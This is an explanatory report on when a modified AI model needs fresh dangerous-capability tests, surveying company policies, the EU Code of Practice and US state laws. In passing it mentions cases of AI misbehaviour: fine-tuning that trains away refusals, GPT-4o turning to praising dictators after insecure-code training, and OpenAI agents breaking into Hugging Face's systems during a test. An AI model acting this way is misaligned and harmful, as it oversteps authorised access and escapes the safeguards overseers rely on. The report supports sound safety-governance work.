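# When a changed AI model needs new safety tests: material changes between capability assessment and release

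## What is tested, and what can change before release?

A capability assessment tests what an AI model can do in dangerous domains such as biology, cyberattack or AI research itself. Developers of the most advanced models run one before release and use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs and who may use it. The model they release often differs slightly from the one they tested. Training may continue after the tests. Engineers may compress the model to make it cheaper to run, and a product team may give it new instructions, more time to reason or access to the web. Customers and outside programmers then alter it further. A full assessment can involve expert panels and trials with human participants, and nobody can repeat all of that for every edit, so developers, regulators and independent testers have to decide which changes invalidate the earlier results.

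### How a language model is made

The models are mostly large language models, programs that respond to text with text, computer code and, increasingly, actions. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the development of such a model into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained as an assistant.

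Developers then post-train the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not, based on human preferences or on whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave better. Throughout training, developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints (some companies say "snapshots").

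According to the same review, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from larger models. An assessment of a checkpoint from early in post-training therefore misses part of a stage that produces much of the recent progress.

### The weights and the configuration

Users interact with a configuration, which is the model's weights together with everything else that shapes its behaviour in use. A configuration includes the numerical precision at which the weights run and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It also includes a reasoning budget, which limits how much text or computation the model may use to think before it answers. A scaffold, the software around the model, may give it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task, and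 filters may block harmful inputs or outputs.

Two configurations of a model can have identical weights and still differ in what users can get from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a pair. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to see what the public will experience.

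### What an assessment produces

The tests produce raw scores and expert ratings. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Biology experts who tried to plan an attack with the model's help gave that help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Developers then compare this evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which their policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judged that the model does not cross the second, the ability to replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. No single score settled the second conclusion,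 for which Anthropic cited the model's weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues for agreeing on thresholds while the tests are still being designed, because disputes do far more damage at the final assessment. This matters even more when comparing two versions of a model, because if the thresholds differ between them, nobody can tell what effect the change to the model had.

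### Three claims about safety

A test result becomes useful for a release decision only as a premise in an argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that developers could offer for the safety of an AI system. Three of their categories correspond to claims that current assessments are meant to support:

- The model cannot do X. Even with its restrictions removed, and with good tools, it fails at the dangerous task.
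- The model will not do X. It has the ability, but it behaves as intended, for instance by refusing.
- The safeguards stop users from getting X. Filters, monitoring and access rules prevent the harm even if the model has the ability and would comply.

(The fourth category, deference to trustworthy AI advisers, is for much more powerful systems.) The second claim is about propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Refusals fall under this claim because training puts them into the weights.

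Evidence for one claim about a model's safety is poor evidence for another. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for dangerous-capability tests, points out that a model may hold hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it. A model may also refuse most requests but give usable instructions in the few cases where it answers. *FUSE* therefore reports knowledge, refusal and harmfulness separately.

Different changes can also undermine each claim. Anything that raises the model's ability threatens the first. A change that makes the model more likely to comply can break the second, even if its ability stays the same or falls. The third can fail without any change to the model, for example if an engineer switches off a filter. It can also fail because the model improved. Clymer and colleagues note that arguments from control measures depend on capability too, and a monitor that caught a weaker model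 may miss a stronger one.

Until recently, safety arguments relied mainly on the first claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones could not. The researcher Buck Shlegeris expected that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" in an early 2025 Transformer article, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. He was roughly right in some domains. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so OpenAI's argument on cyberattack has to rest on its protections. But Anthropic's judgement on novel biological weapons still rests on inability, and a gain in ability is still the main thing that could overturn it.

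### Testing with and without safeguards

If a model refuses to answer a virology question, the tester learns about its propensity to refuse but not what it could have written. Developers therefore often run capability tests on a helpful-only version, which is trained or adjusted to rarely refuse. They also try to get the best performance they can from it by using a high reasoning budget, good prompts and tools, a process called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computation. It adds that tests meant to put an upper bound on risk should use models without mitigations that suppress their capabilities.

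Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued for testing at both stages, before and after the developer adds safeguards. Most of the authors work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their paper sets out four possible results:

- No dangerous capability and strong refusal: the model is probably safe even with public weights.
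- No dangerous capability and weak refusal: release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before the next, stronger model.
- Dangerous capability and strong refusal: access through the developer's own servers may be acceptable, provided nobody can steal the weights or train the refusals away.
- Dangerous capability and weak refusal: the developer should not deploy the model in any form without stronger safeguards.

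The scheme also shows which later changes would make a model less safe. In the second case, the model is safe only because it lacks the ability to cause harm, so the danger is a gain in ability. In the third, safety depends on refusals and access controls, and a slight drop in how often the model refuses harmful requests matters more than a slight gain in ability.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to four models in a short case study, using arbitrary cut-offs of 60% accuracy on hazardous chemistry questions and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough to avoid refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, five points below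 the accuracy cut-off, so a modest update could have moved it above.

Helpful-only testing also has a gap, because the helpful-only version is itself a changed model. Bowen and colleagues note that developers may train for refusal and other goals at the same time, in which case no earlier version without safeguards exists and someone has to make one. For Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered scores on the expert exercises and the tests for known weapons, so Anthropic took several of those results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but it ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final version. The helpful-only snapshot still sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspected that some flaws in its scientific reasoning were more pronounced than in the ordinary model. The card's summary of findings mentions only the final snapshot, and the details come two pages later.

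### Why one result is a lower bound

Let C(w, s) be the score of weights w under set-up s, which covers the prompt, the reasoning budget, the tools and any extra fine-tuning by the tester. Testers try some set-ups and report the best score, M. A determined user can search more widely and reach a best score of C\*, so M ≤ C\*, leaving chance variation aside. If M reaches T, the score that marks danger, the tests have shown the dangerous ability. If M is below T, the developer still needs a reason to believe that C\* is also below T, meaning that the amount the testers missed, C\* − M, is smaller than the margin T − M.

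There is no settled answer on how hard testers should search for ways to raise a model's score. The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that there will always be another way to raise it. The paper considers a rule that testers should outdo the likely attacker, but says this is probably too conservative.

Further training, quantization and distillation replace the weights w, while a larger reasoning budget or a new tool keeps w but adds set-ups that nobody tried. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) estimates the capability ceiling by taking the highest score across several snapshots and a helpful-only version. This guards against testing only a checkpoint that happens to score low, but it does not cover weights produced after the tests.

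The same card includes a conclusion based partly on an early checkpoint. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and an early snapshot of Opus 5 24 hours to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two Opus 5 runs, one delivered 17 unranked designs and the other nothing, because the model got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic treated this as evidence that Opus 5 is the weaker model in biology, but cautioned that it had not run such experiments at scale. Later training might well fix this problem, so applying the result to the released model requires assuming that it did not.

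### Which changes, and who makes them

| Change | What happens | Who makes it, and when | Claim most directly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Someone adjusts the weights on new examples or rewards. | The developer, before release and in updates; customers through fine-tuning services; anyone, if the weights are public | Cannot; will not |
| Safety training | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests or behave better. | The developer, often after capability tests | Will not |
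| Quantization and serving | Engineers store the weights at lower precision, or run them on different software, to cut costs. | The developer or a hosting company, at release or later | Will not |
| Distillation | Developers train one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. | The original developer or a competitor, usually once the larger model exists | All three |
| System prompt | Someone rewrites the model's standing instructions. | The developer for its own product, customers for theirs, at any time | Will not; safeguards |
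| Reasoning budget | Someone lets the model think for longer or shorter before it answers. | The provider by default, often the user for each request | Cannot |
| Tools and scaffold | Programmers connect the model to search, code execution, memory or other copies of itself. | The developer, customers and users, at any time | Cannot; safeguards |

The last column is only a first guess. Some of these changes can also fix problems. When Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, gave worse answers about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat product, and left retraining for future models. Customers make similar edits without the developer's test data. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide for companies that build on other firms' models, advises them never to change the model and the prompt at the same time, and to test after each change.

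Whether the original developer can see a change depends on how it released the model. A company that keeps its weights private can detect a customer's attempt to train away the model's refusals and cut off that customer's access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the company can do neither once the weights are public. Outsiders then make and share fine-tuned, merged and quantized copies that nobody has assessed. One premise of Clymer and colleagues' inability claim is that the system will stay incapable even as people modify it during the deployment period.

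### When a change is material

A material change is one after which earlier test results no longer support the safety conclusion drawn from them. Companies use related wording in their policies. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to a material change in capabilities undermining the justification for accepting a risk. Whether a change is material depends on how it affects the safety conclusion, not on the size of the edit. If a model failed the dangerous tasks at its highest reasoning budget, lowering the budget does not weaken the claim that it cannot do them. Removing one output filter changes no weights but can invalidate the claim about safeguards. The same small gain in capability may be immaterial for a model far below a threshold but material for one just under it. A materially changed model may still be safe, but nobody has the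 evidence to say so.

A simpler approach is to treat any change as creating a new model. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for makers of medical AI, counts any modification as a new model iteration, even when the architecture stays the same. No one then has to judge in advance whether a change matters, a judgement that a developer eager to release has reason to get wrong. However, teams need only reapply the original measures, without rebuilding the whole evaluation, and the framework's closing advice is to reassess after "any material change". Anthropic, by contrast, judged in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 was too close to its predecessor to require new tests under its policy at the time, though it ran automated tests voluntarily, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*.

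*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on how far test results carry over to real uses, argues that testers can often reuse task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts. Claims about the model's outputs, however, need new evidence once the tested version changes materially. The paper says the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the developer wants to make. This approach requires a record of which configuration produced which result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists that kind of version tracking among the unsolved problems for systems that keep changing.

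## How do current policies and laws define a material change?

The first company policies on dangerous capabilities set numeric triggers for new tests, such as a fourfold increase in training computation or a few months of fine-tuning. Current policies and laws rely mostly on judgement. They require developers to reassess a model after a "material", "significant" or "substantial" change, but do not define these words numerically. Numeric thresholds remain mainly in the rules that decide whether a law applies to a model or to a company that modifies one.

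### The early numeric triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied safeguards to levels of capability. It committed the company to testing for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds methods that get twice as much from each unit, effective compute rises fourfold (2 × 2) and the tests are due. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

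In October 2024, Anthropic kept its threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute but extended its time threshold to six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation. It measured both from the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so small changes add up. If each update raises effective compute by 30%, for example, five updates give a factor of 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7, and the sixth takes it to about 4.8 and triggers the tests. A rule with the same threshold that compared each version only with the one before it would not require tests after any of these updates.

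Staff can apply a numeric rule before they know what the new training has done to the model, so the rule is hard to argue away under deadline pressure. But effective compute leaves out changes that need no training, such as a new system prompt, a web browser or a disabled filter, and only a retest triggered by elapsed time would catch them. Even for training, someone has to estimate how much extra compute a better method is equivalent to, which brings back some of the judgement that the number was supposed to replace.

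### The grounds in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI published in July 2025, has the most detailed current wording on material changes. Companies that sign the Code use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

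Before release, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. This must contain a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. The duty to look again depends on that justification. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

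- A condition that the company itself listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. (Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, and inference compute is the computation it uses to answer.)
- The model's use, or the AI systems that contain it, have changed materially or will do so.
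- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, for instance because testing methods have improved.

The last two grounds apply even if the model has not changed. A company may have to redo its assessment because a competitor's similar model caused an accident, or because testers have found a better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities.

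The second ground lists post-training, tools and inference compute as ways a material change can come about, so changing one of them is not automatically material. For example, a company that trains its model for a few more days to shorten its replies can reasonably conclude that nothing material has changed. But a company cannot argue that a model is the same because its weights are the same. The phrase "will change" also covers planned updates, so a company cannot wait for an update's effects to appear before considering them.

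The conditions in the first ground come from Measure 7.2, which requires the company to state in its report when its justification would foreseeably stop holding. For example, a developer whose justification depends on its model failing at long laboratory-planning tasks could list "a version of the model completes half of these tasks" as a condition. If that happened, nobody would need to debate whether the update was large. A company could also write "a significant increase in capability", which would satisfy the wording of the measure but leave undecided what counts as significant. The value of this ground therefore depends on how specific the company is willing to be.

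### The safety margin

The Code also affects which changes count as material by requiring a company to include a safety margin when it decides that a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for factors including capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around or that stop working.

In a hypothetical example, the danger score T is 0.80 and the model's best test score M is 0.60. The company allows 0.10 for ability that the testers missed and 0.05 for later improvement, and it accepts the risk because these add up to less than the 0.20 gap between M and T. An update that raises the score by 0.04 stays within the allowance for later improvement. An update that raises it by 0.12 exceeds that allowance and brings the measured score to 0.72. This is still below T, but adding the 0.10 for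 missed ability gives 0.82, so the company's justification for accepting the risk no longer holds.

The Code does not prescribe this arithmetic, and few risks can be reduced to one score. But its wording implies that a company that claims a narrow margin has less room for untested changes later. The company must also describe in its Model Report, at a high level, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. It would then have difficulty arguing that an update it had described there was unforeseeable.

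### What the company must do, and by when

If a deliberate change triggers the update and the company is going to release the changed model, the Code requires it to finish the full assessment before release. If something else triggers the update, such as an incident, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it to finish the assessment.

A full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis includes state-of-the-art tests, normally with independent outside evaluators. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods, so assessing a material change can take about a month. However, companies need not repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After adding a web browser,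 for example, a developer might reuse the results of its tests of the model's knowledge and redo the tests in which the model acts on its own.

The report may arrive later than the assessment. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can delay the full report, or an update, by up to 15 business days, but it must send an interim version containing the justification without delay.

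A company must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, which covers changes that nobody flagged. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already accepted.

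Between full assessments, companies must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Measure 1.2 of the Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The tests can be automated and need not meet the standards of a full assessment, but depending on the results, the company may have to widen its testing or start the full assessment process. Each company chooses its own trigger points and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. A company could therefore reuse a numeric trigger from the early company policies, such as a fourfold increase in compute.

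### Which versions count as the model

The Code's glossary defines "model" in two ways. A model can have many versions, including ones fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. In comparisons between models, it means a single version.

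Because the scope is broad, the assessment includes a compressed version that serves most of a company's users, even if a stronger version has passed every test. Companies must also describe in the Model Report how the versions differ in safeguards and risk. Under the Code's recitals, unclear parts should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. This reading counts against a company that relabels a changed version to avoid a test.

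The narrow scope lets a company save work by comparing a new version with an old one, called a "safe reference model". To qualify, the old model must normally have completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its report sent to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about how that model works and have no other reasonable grounds to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

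A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has risen.

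All three conditions have to hold. A version with equal scores but weaker refusals meets the benchmark condition but can still fail the condition on known differences. A version trained on new biology data may score no higher on the benchmarks but create a new scenario for harm. The benchmark condition allows a company to disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk. The Code does not specify how many test questions are needed to show that a difference is negligible, but it does require a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error.

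A company that meets the conditions does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and it need not give outside researchers free access to the model for monitoring after release. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update. It must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks.

In principle, a series of small changes could get around such a comparison, just as it could get around a numeric rule that compares each version only with the previous one. If version B is about as safe as A, and C about as safe as B, a long enough chain can end with a version much less safe than A. The Code's wording seems to prevent this. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes "similarly safe" models as having skipped or reduced parts of it, so on the natural reading B cannot be the reference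 for C. But the Code does leave a gap, because a model released before the chapter's publication can be a reference without any assessment under the Code, as long as the company has enough information about it and no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

If a reference model later loses that status, for example because an incident shows it was more dangerous than previously thought, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. In the meantime, the Code does not require the company to withdraw the newer model solely because the reference model lost its status.

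### OpenAI's thresholds and its footnote on derived models

In its own policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company asks a narrower question. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already cover. (A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work.) OpenAI gives four examples:

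- every frontier model that it plans to release to outsiders
- any agentic system, meaning one that acts on its own over many steps, that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant ones used only inside the company
- any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable", such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant features
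- incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability

The first two cover new models and systems. The third is close to the European test because it depends on whether an existing report still holds, and it can apply when the weights stay the same. The fourth is odd because OpenAI can only learn that an update has brought an unexpected increase by testing it or hearing from users. If a routine update goes untested because nobody expects a gain, any gain will go unnoticed until later. To work as written, the framework would need a less intensive check on all updates, but the list does not include one.

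According to a footnote, when OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that did not cross a "High" capability threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. The High threshold marks capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This version no longer has a lower "Medium" level.

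The footnote's presumption covers only models derived from a parent below High, and it concerns safety measures, which are not quite the same as tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed GPT-6 Astra above High, at the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, so the presumption no longer covers copies of the company's most capable model in that domain. The framework also measures changes mainly by capability. If fine-tuning weakens refusals but leaves capability unchanged, nothing in the footnote would flag the change, and the company would have to notice that its Safeguards Report no longer applies.

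For a covered model, OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" with preset pass marks and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the report. It may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with experts, laboratory studies or outside testers. It also makes the final decision on whether an unclear case falls under the framework. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on deployment and safeguards.

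Under section 3.1 of its framework, OpenAI tests a helpful-only version of the model with the highest-capability system settings and the best available scaffolds. This testing already covers some later changes, such as making a high reasoning budget the default. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability and reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve, so in principle progress elsewhere can lead to reassessment of an unchanged model.

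### OpenAI's version of the EU rules

In May 2026 the company added a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in the EU and California. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The Governance Framework doubles as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code of Practice requires, and its section on reporting follows Measure 7.6 closely. The differences are small in wording:

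| Point | European Commission: Code of Practice | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of how capabilities change materially | Further post-training, additional tools, more inference compute | Further post-training |
| Change in use | The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, changes materially. | The model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk. |
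| Every six months | The company supplies an updated report. | The company determines whether to update the report. |
| Exemption for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. | Capabilities have not materially changed. |
| Lighter tests | The company runs them at trigger points throughout the model's life. | The company may run them "from time to time". |

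OpenAI's shorter list need not mean that it ignores new tools, because it presents its grounds as examples and summarizing the Code does not release the company from it. The exemption for unchanged models is the larger difference. If OpenAI updated a model so that it complied with more requests but was no more capable, the Code would require the six-monthly report because the model's propensities had changed, unless one of the other exceptions applied, while OpenAI's wording would require no update because its capabilities had not materially changed.

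OpenAI says that releasing an updated model, or having any reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed, may trigger lighter tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, someone has to suspect a gain in capability before anyone tests for it. Running a lighter test at every updated release would fill that gap, but OpenAI does not commit to this.

The Governance Framework also describes how OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a new threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company that does this with a changed model relies on stronger safeguards instead of claiming that the model lacks the capability. It therefore doesn't need to know exactly how much capability the change added, at least until the model may be near the next threshold. The safeguards still need tests after changes that could weaken them.

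### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to remain the published standard for deciding which updates need tests, but its wording may change. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was in progress. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from mid-November, reported new processes and reviews.

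The interim practices focus more on when OpenAI reviews a model than on what counts as a changed one. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders, even if the model hasn't changed. The September post argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Any further training of that kind would then need a new safety argument, regardless of its expected effect on capability. This default would be stricter than the 2025 framework's presumption about incremental updates, though OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

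Whether a model uses tools has also come to matter more. Since August, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it therefore extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind after the numbers

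In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one built around periodic Risk Reports, which assess the risks of its models together. The factor of four is no longer the trigger. When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to publish an explanation of how the new model affects the report's analysis. This is closer to the European model, in which a company has to explain whether its existing written argument still holds. However, the trigger is poorly suited to a version that is no more capable but behaves worse.

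Google DeepMind also moved from numerical criteria to judgement. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it carries out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need a further assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one. The framework requires this because such changes may alter the model's risk profile or undermine the justification for accepting the risk. This reason also applies to some changes the rule doesn't cover. Weaker refusals, for example, can undermine the justification, but they are neither a new capability nor, in the usual sense, better performance.

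### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through updates.

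A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in its published safety framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Two large developers can therefore lawfully use different criteria, as long as each explains its own.

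The California rule is a duty to disclose, which is weaker than the European duty to finish a new assessment first. A large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk in its report, but it carries out that assessment under its own framework. The rule can still have some force, because regulators can hold a company to a clear criterion that it has published.

OpenAI uses the Governance Framework as its California framework, but it gives little detail on what counts as a material change. Its paragraph on updating reports applies to models subject to the EU AI Act, and the phrase "substantially modified" does not appear. The two trigger points for lighter tests are the closest it comes to a criterion.

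New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. The state then amended the act to bring it closer to California's. The original clause used a spending threshold, whereas under OpenAI's footnote, distilled copies of weaker models count as safe unless there is evidence of a gain.

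### When someone else changes the model

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all further development by the same provider, before and after release. The Commission therefore does not treat a fine-tuned update by the original provider as a new model. The provider's duties continue through each update, and Measure 7.6 of the Code determines when the provider must renew its assessment. European law needs a further rule for companies that modify another provider's model.

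Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier, meaning another company that changes the model, becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission calls the one-third test an indicative criterion.

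Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount. A customer who trains away a model's refusals on a few thousand examples stays far below the threshold, as does anyone who compresses the model or gives it new tools. The threshold determines whom the Commission regulates, but it doesn't measure whether the modified model is still safe. The original provider's assessment has to cover such changes in advance. The Code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the company releases the model, and lists fine-tuning attacks among the pressures to test against.

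### The triggers compared

| Text | Trigger | Measure used | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of 2023 | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | Adjusted training computation; time | Anthropic, by calculation |
| Anthropic, policy of 2024 | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation, since the last comprehensive assessment | Adjusted training computation; accumulated improvements | Anthropic, by calculation |
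| Google DeepMind, framework of 2024 | Sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Adjusted training computation; time | Google DeepMind, by calculation |
| European Commission, Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined; every six months for the most capable models | Capabilities, propensities, affordances, use, incidents, quality of earlier tests | The company, which reports to the AI Office |
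| European Commission, Code of Practice, Appendix 2 | Failure to meet any condition for "similarly safe or safer" ends the exemptions | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores, known differences | The company, which must justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers | Mainly capability; deployment conditions | Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases |
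| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Basis for accepting the risk materially undermined; a decision every six months on whether to update | Mainly capability; use in OpenAI's systems; incidents | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, policy of 2026 | Release of a model significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report | Capability | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, framework of 2025 | First external deployment; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Capability and performance | Google DeepMind |
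| California, SB 53 | Deployment of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (requires a report) | Undefined in the statute | The developer; a large one must publish how it decides |
| European Commission, guidelines of 2025 | Modification by another company with more than a third of the original training computation (makes that company a provider) | Training computation | The modifier, by calculation |

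## Why can a small change to the weights alter behaviour so much?

How much an update changes a model's behaviour depends less on the update's size than on which weights it changes and in which direction. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the European threshold for companies that modify another provider's model. Yet in 2025, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code.

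### What counts as small

An update can be small in the number of training examples it uses, the computation it takes, the number of parameters (another word for weights) it trains, or the distance it moves the weights from where they started. An update that is small by one of these measures is often large by another, and none of them measures behaviour.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a model that takes little compute. Engineers freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to W, so the new matrix is W′ = W + BA. The rank of the update is the number of columns in B. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds about 26 million numbers, and a rank-one update trains only 10,240. But BA is the same size as W, so the update can alter all 26 million entries.

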